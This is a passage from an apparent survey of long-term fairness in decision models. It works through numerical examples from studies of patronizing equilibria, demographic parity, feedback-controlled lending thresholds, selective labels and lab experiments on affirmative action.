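Demographic parity would require Coate and Loury's employers to promote the same share of each group. If they believe that group B is less qualified, they can comply by lowering B's threshold, raising A's, or both. When B is small, employers lose less by lowering B's threshold because this changes decisions about fewer people. But too low a threshold weakens the incentive to invest, since people expect promotion anyway. Fewer members of B then become qualified, which confirms the employers' belief. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium.

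Coate and Loury's numerical example uses the earlier test with three results, but 30% of qualified workers and 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear score. An employer gains two thirds as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one, so it promotes people with unclear scores only if it thinks at least half of their group is qualified. Costs are again uniform between 0 and 1. Let the better job be worth $w=0.7$, which is within the range they give, and let group A be 95% of the workforce.

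Without a fairness rule, employers can promote members of A with unclear scores and reject members of B with unclear scores. Then $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of A and $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$ of B invest, and employers promote 65% of A and 34% of B. Parity requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. Promoting members of B with unclear scores raises B's rate to 59%. To close the remaining gap, employers can promote members of B who clearly failed, losing one unit on each, or reject members of A with unclear scores, losing 0.09 units on each. Because A is 19 times as large as B, employers would have to reject 19 members of A, losing 1.8 units, to narrow the gap as much as promoting one more member of B would. They therefore promote members of B who clearly failed.

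Suppose employers promote a share $\alpha$ of the members of B who fail. Investing is then worth only $0.56(1-\alpha)$. If employers believe that a share $b$ of the group is qualified, parity requires $\alpha = (0.56-b)/(1-b)$, so B's rate follows

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{1-b_t}.$$

B's qualification rate has equilibria at 44% and 56%. Each round multiplies a small deviation from 44% by 0.79 and one from 56% by 1.27, so only the lower equilibrium is stable. Starting at 49%, the rate falls to 48.3%, 47.7% and 47.1% in the first three rounds, and eventually to 44%. The two groups' promotion rates stay equal throughout, but the gap between their qualification rates grows from 7 points to 12. In the end, employers promote about a fifth of the members of B who clearly fail the test.

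The outcome here depends on group size. If the groups were equally large, employers would accept everyone in B with an unclear score and turn away about a fifth of those with unclear scores in A. The qualification gap would shrink from 7 points to 1.5 in one round and then disappear, with 56% of each group qualified.

Coate and Loury also give a condition under which parity is bound to remove the stereotype. Let $a(\theta)$ be the share of a group that employers promote at threshold $\theta$ after workers have adjusted to it:

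$$a(\theta) = s(\theta)\,[1-F_1(\theta)] + [1-s(\theta)]\,[1-F_0(\theta)], \qquad s(\theta) = H\big(w\,[F_0(\theta)-F_1(\theta)]\big).$$

Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate in any equilibrium, so $a(\theta_A)=a(\theta_B)$. If $a$ always falls as the threshold rises, the two thresholds must be equal, and both groups then invest equally. A higher threshold always excludes some people, but it may also lead others to qualify. If the second effect is stronger at any threshold, $a$ does not always fall.

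It holds in the earlier example with smoothly varying scores, where a group could settle at 0% or 50%. In that example, $a(\theta) = (1-\theta)^2 + 16\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^3$ decreases throughout from 1 to 0, so under parity the groups can settle only at equal rates.

As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that parity removes stereotypes if scores reveal little about who has invested, or if the average worker's cost of investing exceeds even the strongest possible incentive. The example with 56% and 44% meets neither condition, because a clear fail proves that someone did not invest, and the strongest incentive, 0.56, exceeds the average cost of 0.5. They prove that if $a$ rises with the threshold over some range below the threshold that gives the strongest incentive, patronizing equilibria exist for some payoffs when group B is small enough. They also point out that even parity that removes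 stereotypes may leave both groups worse off, because employers may lower their opinion of A instead of raising their opinion of B.

### Parity when people copy and when firms learn

Raab and Liu simulated demographic parity in their model and also found a patronizing equilibrium. With the payoffs from their main example, two towns of equal size that start at 60% and 30% change as follows.

| Round | Town A qualified | Town B qualified | Approved in each town |
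|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 49% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | 79% | 9% | 61% |
| 3 | 85% | 3% | 69% |
| Long run | 88% | 0% | 75% |

A common threshold would have kept the gap near 30 points. Parity does worse because a stricter threshold makes qualification relatively more attractive in this model, which is also what makes the overall rate stable. To equalize approvals, the bank has to be more lenient in the town with fewer qualified residents, which makes qualification less attractive where it is already rare. Parity therefore pushes unequal towns apart near any stable equilibrium where both qualified and unqualified residents remain. How far they move depends on the payoffs, including the very high success of 5.5 for unqualified borrowers.

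The same rule works well in Baek and Makhdoumi's hiring model. Suppose group A is in the active state, where the firm hires a constant share of its applicants, and hiring from group B is heading for zero. If the firm hires the same share of B as of A, even for one round, B moves to its own active state, provided it has one.

The proof has two cases. If B is at least as large as A, an equal hiring rate gives the firm at least as many recruits from B as from A, and therefore enough information to keep hiring from B. If B is smaller, A's hiring rate is higher than the rate B would have in its active state, so the firm gets more information than it needs to keep hiring from B. When parity fails, B has no active state, and hiring more of its members would help only briefly.

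Parity may not last once the firm can choose freely again. In the earlier example with groups of 2,400 and 1,200 applicants, keeping the smaller group at the larger group's rate of 12.4% for a year would rescue it, but its rate would then settle at 6.7%.

The result differs from Coate and Loury's because an extra acceptance has different effects in the two models. In the hiring model, applicants' skills are fixed and each additional recruit makes the firm's judgement of the group more accurate, so more acceptances always help the group. In Coate and Loury's model, employers already know as much as the test can reveal, and extra promotions change workers' incentives, sometimes for the worse. A real employer would probably produce both effects. Baek and Makhdoumi's result about parity assumes that applicants don't change their skills, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

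### What an extra approval does to a borrower

Loans can also change borrowers directly, without any copying or learning. Liu and colleagues study how a fairness rule affects a group's average credit score after one round. They use an outcome curve, which plots the average change in score against the share of the group that the bank approves when it accepts the safest applicants first.

Take the earlier figures of 75 points gained for repayment and 150 lost for default. Suppose that chances of repayment in group B range evenly from 0 to 100%. If the bank approves the safest share $\beta$, the group's average score changes by

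$$\int_{1-\beta}^{1} (225\,p - 150)\,dp = 75\beta - 112.5\beta^2.$$

A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment approves 20% of the group, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. The gain peaks at 12.5 points when the bank approves a third of the group and falls to zero at two thirds. Approval rates between 20% and 47% raise the average more than the bank's own choice of 20% does, and rates between 47% and 67% raise it less. Above 67%, the loans lower the average score, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

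Where parity falls on this curve depends on the group's size. Suppose chances of repayment in group A are spread evenly from 71% to 100%, so that the bank would approve 70% of A without a rule. Under parity, the bank must choose one approval rate for both groups.

| B's share of applicants | Approval rate under parity | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | +12.4 |
| 20% | 47% | +10.5 |
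| 10% | 56% | +6.7 |
| 1% | 68% | −1.2 |

Parity helps B when B makes up more than a fifth of applicants. When B is smaller, parity helps less than having no rule, and when B is under 2% of applicants, it lowers B's average score. Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way. It can also make the bank lend *less* to the disadvantaged group if a common threshold already approves a larger share of that group's qualified members. Liu and colleagues find cases where parity harms and equal opportunity helps, and cases of the reverse.

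Without a fairness rule, the bank in this model never causes active harm as long as it is more cautious about lending than borrowers should be about borrowing for their own sake. The case for a rule is stronger if the bank underestimates group B's ability to repay, because it then approves too few people and an increase has more room to help. The model assumes that a rejection leaves a score unchanged on average. If rejections hurt applicants, more approvals would look better.

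A fairer policy can also benefit the bank later. Valdrighi and colleagues adapt the same lending model and consider a bank that gives some weight to the worst-off group without lowering any group's approval rate, which they call Rawlsian fairness. Giving fairness enough weight benefits both the bank and the disadvantaged group if disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point become less costly to the bank after an approval than after a rejection. With the figures above, such applicants gain 30 points on average from a loan. If the policy may also lower the advantaged group's approval rate, the bank's savings on the disadvantaged group must outweigh its losses on the advantaged group.

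However, the bank's gain doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. If every wrong prediction lowers the bank's payoff, the bank can gain because more people have become predictably unable to repay.

Zhang and colleagues follow such effects over many rounds. They distinguish a "leg-up" effect, in which approval makes people more likely to be qualified next time, from a "lack of motivation" effect, in which approval makes them less likely to be. Suppose an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.5 after an approval and 0.2 after a rejection. If parity leads the bank to approve 100 more unqualified members of group B, then on average 30 more of them become qualified than if they had been rejected. If the probabilities are swapped, 30 fewer do.

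Their theorem covers groups with the same score distributions but different responses, and assumes a single equilibrium. When the leg-up effect dominates for everyone, both parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap or leave it unchanged. When lack of motivation dominates, neither rule narrows the gap and both can widen it. The group that is behind stays behind in either case. The gap comes from the fixed difference in responses, since groups that also had the same responses would end up equal with or without the rule.

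Zhang and colleagues also simulated white and Black borrowers, using credit scores and assuming a leg-up effect. Parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity. But the researchers chose the response probabilities themselves, so the simulation doesn't show which effect real loans have.

### Two ways of reaching parity

A bank with a perfect classifier can reach parity by rejecting qualified people in one group or approving unqualified people in the other. Mouzannar and colleagues show that these methods have very different long-term effects. The isolated towns at 20% and 40% are a convenient case for testing this.

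If the towns are equally large and a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank loses less by turning qualified people away than by lending to unqualified ones. It lends to only half of the qualified residents in the town where 40% qualify, so 20% of residents have loans in each town. An unqualified resident's chance of qualifying is now 4% in both. After one year, the qualified shares are 34% and 19%, and the gap has narrowed from 20 points to 15. It keeps narrowing until both shares reach zero, although one of them would have climbed to 70% without the rule.

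This fits a general result from Mouzannar and colleagues. They prove that if qualified people are always at least as likely to stay qualified as others are to become qualified, turning people away leads to equality from almost any starting point. This approach never leaves the population better qualified in the long run than having no fairness rule, and may leave it worse.

If the town at 40% has more than 80% of the population, the bank prefers to lend to unqualified residents of the town at 20%. If these borrowers' shops create jobs and guarantors like anyone else's, residents of the town at 20% have a 16% chance of qualifying. The town rises to 28.6% after one year and eventually joins the other at 70%. If the shops fail immediately and help nobody, the town declines to zero as before, and the bank ends up lending to 70% of the town's residents, none of whom repay.

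Mouzannar and colleagues can't guarantee that this rule leads to equality, but they prove that if it does, the population ends up at least as well qualified as without it. They connect this result to the debate over the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that admitting underprepared people can reduce the number who eventually qualify. In their model, either side can be right, depending on how people respond.

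A fairness rule can also prevent groups from becoming equal when they would have done so without it. Approving unqualified people can leave the group that was behind stuck at a lower qualification rate. In Zhang and colleagues' model, if the groups have different score distributions, parity and equal opportunity both prevent an equality that would otherwise emerge.

### Separate thresholds for each group

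Raab and Liu also let the bank maximize its profit separately in each town, a policy they call laissez-faire. When 60% of residents are qualified in one town and 30% in the other, the bank is more lenient in the better-qualified town. It approves 64% of residents there and 29% in the other town, which violates demographic parity. Among qualified residents, it approves 91% in the better-qualified town and 75% in the other, which violates equalized odds.

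Yet this policy closes the gap. The stricter threshold gives people in the town that is behind more reason to become qualified, while the lenient one gives people in the town that is ahead less reason to do so. The rates are 50% and 38% after one round, 46% and 41% after two, and both approach 43%. Once the towns are equal, their thresholds are the same and the bank meets both criteria.

Separate thresholds also sustain the stereotype in Coate and Loury's model. Each group develops independently under them, so they close a gap only if both groups would reach the same equilibrium on their own. In Raab and Liu's main example, each town has only one stable rate between 0% and 100%. But in their variant with a tipping point at 10%, a town that starts at 60% would reach 87% under its own threshold, while a town that starts at 5% would fall towards zero. A common threshold would leave the second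 town much better off. If the towns were equally large, the first would settle at about 99% and the second at about 75%.

The table compares the rules across mechanisms. The row on imitation refers to Raab and Liu's main example.

| What keeps the gap going | One threshold for everyone | Demographic parity | Separate profit-maximizing thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' beliefs affect investment | Closes the gap, perhaps at the lower rate | Closes it if a higher threshold always means fewer promotions; otherwise it may create a patronizing equilibrium | Gap can last if a group has several stable rates |
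| People copy others in their own town | Preserves the ratio of odds | Widens the gap | Close the gap |
| The firm learns from recent recruits | Closes the gap if the firm pools its records and scores mean the same in both groups | Brings the other group to its active state, if it has one | Gap lasts if the groups start on opposite sides of the tipping point |
| Groups respond differently to decisions | Gap generally remains | Tends to narrow the gap if approval helps people qualify, and to widen it if approval discourages them | Gap generally remains |
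| A group's approval rate affects its later qualifications, and the classifier is perfect | Gap lasts if the groups start on opposite sides of a tipping point | Turning away qualified people closes the gap, at the same rate or a lower one; approving unqualified people may close it | Same as one threshold |

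## Designing policies that close a gap and keep it closed

A fairness rule such as demographic parity constrains each round of decisions regardless of their later effects. A designer can instead start from the state the groups should reach, usually high and equal qualification rates, and look for decisions that lead there. Judging such a policy requires knowing which state the model settles in while the policy runs, and how that state changes once the policy ends.

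### Steering two towns towards each other

In the imitation model, a common threshold preserves the ratio between two towns' odds of qualification, so closing the gap requires a different threshold for each town. Raab and Liu use feedback control to work out how far apart the thresholds should be. Feedback control is an engineering method that measures an error in each round and corrects in proportion to it.

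Suppose the towns are in equilibrium, so that qualified and unqualified residents have the same average success $W$. If the bank moves town $g$'s threshold by a small amount $\Delta\theta_g$, the town's next qualification rate changes by about

$$\Delta s_g = m\,s_g(1-s_g)\,\Delta\theta_g, \qquad m = \frac{1}{W}\,\frac{d(W_1-W_0)}{d\theta}.$$

The bank wants each town to move towards the overall rate $\bar{s}$ by the same fraction of its distance from it. Dividing by $s_g(1-s_g)$ gives the rule

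$$\Delta\theta_g = -\epsilon\,\frac{s_g-\bar{s}}{s_g(1-s_g)},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the correction. The gap then shrinks by a fraction $m\epsilon$ per round. If the towns are equally large, one rises as much as the other falls, so the overall rate stays the same and the bank has no reason to change its usual threshold.

Take two equal towns at 58% and 28%, close to the equilibrium in Raab and Liu's main example. Each is 15 points from the overall rate of 43%, so the changes are

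$$\Delta\theta_A = -\frac{0.15\,\epsilon}{0.58\times 0.42} = -0.616\,\epsilon, \qquad \Delta\theta_B = \frac{0.15\,\epsilon}{0.28\times 0.72} = 0.744\,\epsilon.$$

The less qualified town gets the *stricter* threshold. In this example $m$ is about 1.24, so a stricter threshold makes qualification relatively more attractive. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the rates are 56% and 30% after one round. The gap falls from 30 points to about 15 after five rounds, about 8 after ten, and less than one after about 26.

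A bank that got the sign of $m$ wrong would widen the gap by about 12% a round. In this model, $m$ is positive at any stable equilibrium where both kinds of resident remain, but negative at an unstable one. Raab and Liu switch to a negative $\epsilon$ for a setting that has only an unstable equilibrium. Other mechanisms can also reverse the advice. In Baek and Makhdoumi's hiring model, a stricter standard for the group with fewer recruits would leave the firm with even less information about that group.

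Feedback control resembles the separate profit-maximizing thresholds that closed the gap in the same model. For these score distributions, the two policies coincide when the towns are nearly equal and $\epsilon$ is one half. A smaller $\epsilon$ closes the gap more slowly but treats the towns more alike. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bank at first approves 85% of qualified residents in town A and 81% in town B, compared with 83% in both under a common threshold.

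### Who pays for the stricter threshold

If town B has 1,000 residents, the first correction denies loans to about 5 qualified and 12 unqualified residents who would have got one under the common threshold. It does this to improve their neighbours' incentives. The policy therefore burdens individuals in the disadvantaged town for the sake of the town's future qualification rate.

Raab and Liu suggest combining the correction with a universal subsidy, which lowers the threshold for everyone, so that nobody loses a loan they would have received under the common threshold. In the example, the bank would lower both thresholds by 0.074, so that town B would face the common threshold and town A would face one 0.136 lower.

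This protects the 17 residents at first, but it does little for town B. All the extra loans go to town A, where the leniency lowers the qualification rate from 58% to 54%, while B stays at 28%. The overall rate drops to 41%, so the bank raises its common threshold from 0.03 to 0.07 for the next round. B starts to improve only then, and its residents now face a stricter threshold than before the programme began. The guarantee holds only relative to each round's common threshold.

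### Temporary and permanent measures

The bank can stop feedback control early without losing the reduction in the gap. Any pair of rates that averages 43% is an equilibrium, so the gap between the towns does not widen again. If the bank went back to a common threshold after ten rounds, a gap of about 8 points would remain.

A universal subsidy on its own has no lasting effect. Raab and Liu show this for small subsidies and say that a temporary one would probably have to be large to change the gap permanently. But the conserved odds ratio implies that size alone doesn't help. If the towns are at their long-run rates of 57.8% and 28.1% and the bank lowers everyone's threshold by 0.2 for one round, the rates fall to 52% and 24%. Both then climb back, because only one pair of rates has both the old odds ratio and an average of 43%. A larger subsidy could change the outcome only by pushing the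 towns past a tipping point, and even then the odds ratio would stay the same.

Making the subsidy permanent is worse in this example. The towns stop changing only when they face a threshold of 0.03. With a permanent discount of 0.2, the threshold the bank calculates before the discount must be 0.23, which happens when only 34% of people are qualified. The towns end up at 47% and 20%, facing the same threshold as before.

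Hiring works differently because each group has its own tipping point. Baek and Makhdoumi conclude that a strong intervention can succeed even if it is short, while a mild one can fail however long it lasts. The programmes below all start from the earlier example of a group of 1,200 applicants whose hires had fallen to 3 a year, and which needs about 50 to recover.

| Extra hires | Total | Hires in the final year | After the programme |
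|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in one year | 50 | 53 | Rises towards 81 a year |
| 20 a year for four years | 80 | 64 | Rises towards 81 a year |
| 10 a year for ten years | 100 | 11 | Falls to zero |

Only the most expensive programme fails. The four-year programme succeeds because each year's recruits help the firm judge the next year's applicants, but stopping it after three years would waste all 60 extra hires. Anything else that reduces the noise enough, such as more interviews, would work.

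Baek and Makhdoumi tentatively apply this reasoning to American colleges. The Supreme Court banned affirmative action in admissions in 2023, and early data showed Black enrolment falling at three quarters of colleges. They suggest this may mean that decades of affirmative action had not produced a state that could sustain itself. However, a lasting disadvantage in schools or family wealth would produce the same decline, so enrolment figures alone are no reason to prefer their explanation.

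Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, limit the intervention to one stage of a career. Firms must hire both groups at equal rates into temporary jobs, but can fill permanent jobs with whoever has the best record. Good records raise the group's reputation and encourage its later members to invest, so the rule need not last forever. Under certain conditions, this leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than under group-blind hiring or statistical discrimination. It also addresses Coate and Loury's worry about patronizing equilibria, since workers hired under the rule still have to perform well to get a permanent job.

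### Learning a policy when the dynamics are unknown

All these calculations assume that the designer knows how people respond. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) make the same assumption in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, where they look for one fixed policy that takes a population to a chosen fair state from any starting point. They model each person's changes as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. This suits a borrower whose score depends on his or her own loans, but it does not directly cover towns where a resident's prospects depend on how many neighbours are qualified.

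In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) do not assume that the population's dynamics are known in advance. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over many rounds. They prove limits on the loss and unfairness that accumulate while the program learns, and test the approach on simulated populations that follow evolutionary dynamics. The program may incur short-term losses to reach a better equilibrium, but outside simulation it would have to learn by experimenting on people.

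Selective labels add a further problem because outcomes are missing for rejected applicants. If a program fills them in with predictions and minimizes the estimated gap, prediction errors may make that gap shrink without reducing the true one. Valdrighi and colleagues, in their paper on selective labels, split the tolerance for the true gap equally between the estimated gap and the bias from the predictions. If each is at most half the tolerance, the true gap is within it.

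The lender has to infer this bias from people it accepted. Their algorithm, SELLF, gives more weight to accepted people who resemble rejected ones. This weighting becomes unreliable when accepted and rejected people have little in common, so SELLF also penalizes policies that separate them too sharply. In practice, a lender using SELLF accepts some risky applicants to learn about them. The theory requires that every kind of person who might be rejected had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy, and a strict threshold would leave some people with no chance.

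Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in three simulations that start from real data:

- In the lending test, credit scores run from 1 to 10 and move by one point after a repayment or a default. The gap is the difference in approval rates among people who would repay.
- In the bail test, a released defendant who reoffends gets one more prior offence on record. The gap is the difference between Black and white defendants in how often the decision is correct.
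- In the school test, based on Brazil's national exam, selection for a preparatory course raises a student's chance of passing. The gap is the difference in pass rates.

The tolerance was 0.05, and each program trained for 500,000 steps. The table gives the average true gap, followed by the final reward, which includes a starting stock of 1,000. POCAR is an earlier fairness algorithm.

| Program | Lending | Bail | School |
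|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward only | 0.38 / 1,625 | 0.09 / 999 | 0.15 / 1,220 |
| POCAR, accepted people's outcomes only | 0.37 / 1,627 | 0.06 / 839 | 0.14 / 1,203 |
| POCAR, everyone's outcomes | 0.05 / 1,157 | 0.08 / 920 | 0.12 / 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03 / 1,246 | 0.05 / 991 | 0.12 / 1,132 |

The lending result is impressive, even with the figure of 0.05 given in the paper's text. POCAR fails there without full information because all the creditworthy people in its records have loans, so those records show no gap to correct. But fairness is expensive in this test, since the lender earns 246 instead of 625, excluding the starting stock.

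A version of SELLF that always rejects the least promising applicants also did well, with gaps of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.14. Only the school test measures a gap in qualification, though, and no program came close to the tolerance on that test. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that the students' starting position and the simulated changes in their chances matter more than who gets into the course.

### What fairness costs over time

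Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a decision-maker must give up. They call a policy fair if the groups' average scores afterwards differ by at most $\alpha$, and define the price of fairness as the worst case, over all situations $I$, of

$$1-\frac{\text{highest profit under a fair policy in } I}{\text{highest profit in } I}.$$

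Keeping the gap from widening can cost the bank most of its profit in a single round. Suppose everyone in group A is certain to repay, everyone in group B has an 80% chance, and the bank breaks even at 80%. With the earlier figures of 75 points gained for repayment and 150 lost for default, a loan raises a score by 75 points in A and by 30 on average in B. If the bank may not widen the gap in average scores, it can lend to at most 40% of A, even if it lends to everyone in B. All of its profit comes from A, so it loses at least 60% of that profit. Jabbari and Wang prove that the loss can approach 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero, even if the groups have almost the same score distribution. That can happen when nearly everyone in both groups is too risky for a loan and the bank earns its entire profit from the few people who differ.

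They find that a simple investment policy can make the price small over many rounds. The bank lends to people whose scores it expects to rise, including some on whom it loses money at first. Scores have a maximum, so these borrowers eventually reach the top in both groups, and the bank profits from them from then on.

The proof needs strong assumptions. If scores change after every loan, a borrower's chance of failure must be at most $\beta/(N x_{\max})$, where $\beta$ is a lower bound on group A's advantage in average score from people worth lending to, $x_{\max}$ is the top score and $N$ is a large constant. With a five-point advantage, a top score of 100 and $N=10$, that limit is 0.5%, far below the 20% risk at which the bank in the example breaks even. Each success must also cut the risk by at least two thirds. In a second version of the result, people can try several times before their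 score changes, and the price of fairness is zero. But this version assumes that the expected change is a positive whole number at every score, which, taken literally, means that loans are not expected to harm anyone.

A simulation by Jabbari and Wang suggests that the idea can work under weaker conditions. They simulated a million people with artificial scores for 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than maximizing each round's profit, although the repayment chances violated one of the assumptions. Their test with real credit scores of white and Black Americans covers only one round. In that test, the bank had to tolerate a larger gap than with the artificial scores before fairness cost it nothing.

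Valdrighi and colleagues, in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, also use credit scores of white and Black Americans, and let borrowers respond once. The lender minimizes a weighted sum of its own loss and the rejection rate of the worse-off group. A default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns. A default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points, and a rejection lowers it by 50. With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants is about 655. For any policy chosen with a fairness weight below a certain level, some fairer policy turns out better for one side and no worse for the other.

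| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight worth choosing | Threshold for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants is the same in all these cases. The lender gains because it can lend again to people who repay and refuse those who default. Lending to an applicant at the break-even point costs nothing on average the first time and may be profitable the second time. The result depends on which definition of fairness the lender uses. When the lender instead minimized the difference between the groups' rejection rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the sample. Its loss after deployment was then lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

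Valdrighi and colleagues also tested their warning that a lender can gain while borrowers become worse off. They simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score and default lowers it by 150 points, and compared a lender that cares about profit with one that cares about accuracy. As the lenders gave more weight to fairness, more Black applicants got loans, more of them defaulted, and their average qualification fell. The profit-focused lender never gained from this, but the accuracy-focused lender did because defaults became easier to predict. For example, if an applicant's chance of repaying falls from 50% to 20%, a lender that predicts default is wrong only 20% of the time instead of 50%. Anyone evaluating a policy should therefore track qualification itself, since it can fall while accuracy and measured fairness improve.

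### When no threshold is enough

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, describe a mortgage market where changing the threshold cannot help the disadvantaged group catch up. Each applicant has a probability $\pi$ of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone above a common threshold. A timely payment raises a borrower's $\pi$ by $k$, a late payment lowers it by $ck$, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. The expected change for a borrower is

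$$k\,[\pi - c(1-\pi)],$$

which is positive if $\pi$ is above $c/(1+c)$. If a late payment does twice as much harm as a timely one does good, so that $c=2$, this break-even point is two thirds.

The equations are the same for both groups. Suppose the advantaged group has at least as large a share of its members above every level of $\pi$ as the other group. At any threshold of two thirds or more, people with a higher $\pi$ gain at least as much as people with a lower one, so the advantaged group's average rises at least as much. As long as nobody reaches 0 or 1, the gap can't shrink. A threshold of exactly two thirds gives both groups their highest possible average, so it is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other threshold would improve one group's average without lowering the other's.

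A threshold can shrink the gap, although Zhang and Hosoi state that none can. If everyone in the advantaged group has a $\pi$ of 55%, everyone in the other group has 45%, and the threshold is 50%, only the advantaged group gets loans. With $c=2$ and $k=0.1$, these loans lower its average $\pi$ by 3.5 points, and the gap narrows from 10 points to 6.5. The disadvantaged group gains nothing, though, which supports their main argument that a threshold can narrow the gap only by abandoning the Pareto-optimal policy.

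Jabbari and Wang's investment policy also lends to everyone above the break-even point, and they expect it to narrow the gap. The two papers differ mainly in how often borrowers fail. If failures are rare, almost everyone who gets loans reaches the maximum, and the leading group can rise no further while the other catches up. In the mortgage model, a borrower at 70% pays late almost a third of the time, and anyone who falls below the threshold stays there. In the long run, each group splits into people who always pay and people who never get another loan.

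Zhang and Hosoi therefore consider changing $c$, the penalty for paying late. Lenders could take fewer points off a borrower's credit score for a single late payment, or let more people postpone payments in a crisis. Suppose there is enough money to halve the penalty for the disadvantaged group, or to reduce it by a quarter for everyone. If $c$ starts at 2, the first option lowers that group's break-even point from 67% to 50%, and the second lowers everyone's to 60%.

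To compare such options, they estimated the risk of late payment for Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts, using four features of each loan. White applicants had the advantage at every level they checked. In simulations of 20 rounds with $c$ above 1, if a large reduction in the penalty was possible, the best choice was to lower it for everyone. If only a small reduction was possible, a policymaker who cared mostly about equality would change only the threshold, at white applicants' expense, while one who cared mostly about the overall level of repayment would lower the penalty only for Black applicants, because the same money achieved more for them.

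With $c$ below 1, both groups eventually reached full repayment without any help. The recommendation therefore depends on the value of $c$, which Zhang and Hosoi did not estimate. They cite evidence that the penalties for late mortgage payments are milder than those for car loans and credit cards.

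## Checking a model against evidence

An unmeasured parameter such as this penalty can change which policy performs best in a model. It can also leave the cause of a gap uncertain, because models with opposite explanations can fit the same data equally well.

### Two explanations for one gap

Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, that the groups are the same size, and that these figures have been steady for years. As before, $\sigma_g$ is the qualified share among the people whom a member of group $g$ knows, which under complete segregation is the group's own rate, $s_g$. One possible model is symmetric:

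$$s_g[t+1] = \sigma_g - 2\,(\sigma_g-0.2)(\sigma_g-0.5)(\sigma_g-0.8).$$

It has stable equilibria at 20% and 80% and a tipping point at 50%, so the gap exists only because the groups started on different sides of 50%. A second model draws each group towards a fixed level of its own:

$$s_g[t+1] = \sigma_g + 0.36\,(L_g-\sigma_g), \qquad L_A = 0.8,\; L_B = 0.2.$$

Under complete segregation, both models predict 80% and 20% forever. In both, a small deviation is also multiplied by 0.64 each round. Even a long, accurate record of ordinary years therefore can't show which model is right, but larger changes can help.

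| Change | Symmetric model | Model with fixed levels |
|---|---|---|
| B raised to 22% for one round | 21% next round, eventually 20% | 21% next round, eventually 20% |
| B raised to 45% for one round | 44% next round, eventually 20% | 36% next round, eventually 20% |
| B raised to 60% for one round | 62% next round, eventually 80% | 46% next round, eventually 20% |
| A tenth of everyone's acquaintances now come from the other group | Gap of 51 points next round, eventually 0 | Gap of 52 points next round, eventually 44 |
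| Both groups start again at 60% | Both reach 80% | A returns to 80%, B to 20% |

If a programme raises B to 45%, the gain disappears in both models, so the failure of a temporary programme is not evidence of a fixed difference. The speed of the decline would tell us more. With integration it is the other way round, because the first results look alike and the models separate only later. After five rounds the gaps are 33 and 45 points. (In the symmetric model both groups end up at 50%, from where a small disturbance would carry them together to 80% or 20%.)

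A lasting gain wouldn't rule out every fixed difference between the groups either. Group B's tipping point might be 55% instead of 50%, and its gain would still last after a large enough push.

### Beliefs in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can make the groups identical, which rules out inherent differences as an explanation. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, tested Coate and Loury's prediction that affirmative action can either end a stereotype or lead to a patronizing equilibrium. Participants played the workers, and a computer made the firms' decisions. The participants readily reproduced most features of the outcome in which the stereotype ends, but their behaviour diverged from the patronizing equilibrium.

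This suggests that lenient standards may discourage people less than the theory implies. But in a 2013 experiment with a similar design, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd found that workers invested significantly more after affirmative action ended than while it was in force. Neither experiment can show whether employers' beliefs would sustain a stereotype, because the firms in both were programmed and had no beliefs to revise.

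In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) had people play both firms and workers. A firm earned 1,600 points from hiring a worker who had invested, 400 from hiring one who had not, and 1,200 from hiring nobody. Hiring was therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the worker had invested was at least two thirds. Workers chose whether to invest before they knew whether they would be hired, and investing was worthwhile only if they were likely enough to be hired. Everyone could see the worker's colour, green or purple, and recent rates of investment and hiring for each colour.

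The experiment had four stages:

- At first, investing cost purple workers so much that it never paid.
- The researchers then made the costs equal. In almost all sessions, purple workers still invested less and firms still hired fewer of them.
- Next, firms received a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and the difference practically disappeared.
- When the subsidy ended, the difference returned.

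The second stage directly shows that an unequal history can sustain a gap between identical groups. The fourth confirms that a gap can return after a temporary policy ends, even when the groups don't differ. Doubling the length of the policy produced some lasting improvement, but a subsidy large enough to make hiring always profitable had no lasting effect.

Dianat and colleagues also asked participants what they expected, and firms' beliefs about purple workers barely changed during the subsidy. In the models' terms, the policy changed firms' decisions without changing the state. For example, if a firm thinks that half of purple workers invest, it expects to earn 1,000 points on average from hiring one, which is less than 1,200. A subsidy of 400 makes hiring worthwhile, but the firm stops when the subsidy ends because its beliefs are the same as before.

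The experiment's payoffs make it a limited test of Coate and Loury's model. Workers who were certain of a job had the strongest reason to invest, but in the model they have none, so the experiment could not produce a patronizing equilibrium. It also provides little evidence about how real stereotypes began, because the researchers created the initial disadvantage themselves.

### Cashiers and biased managers

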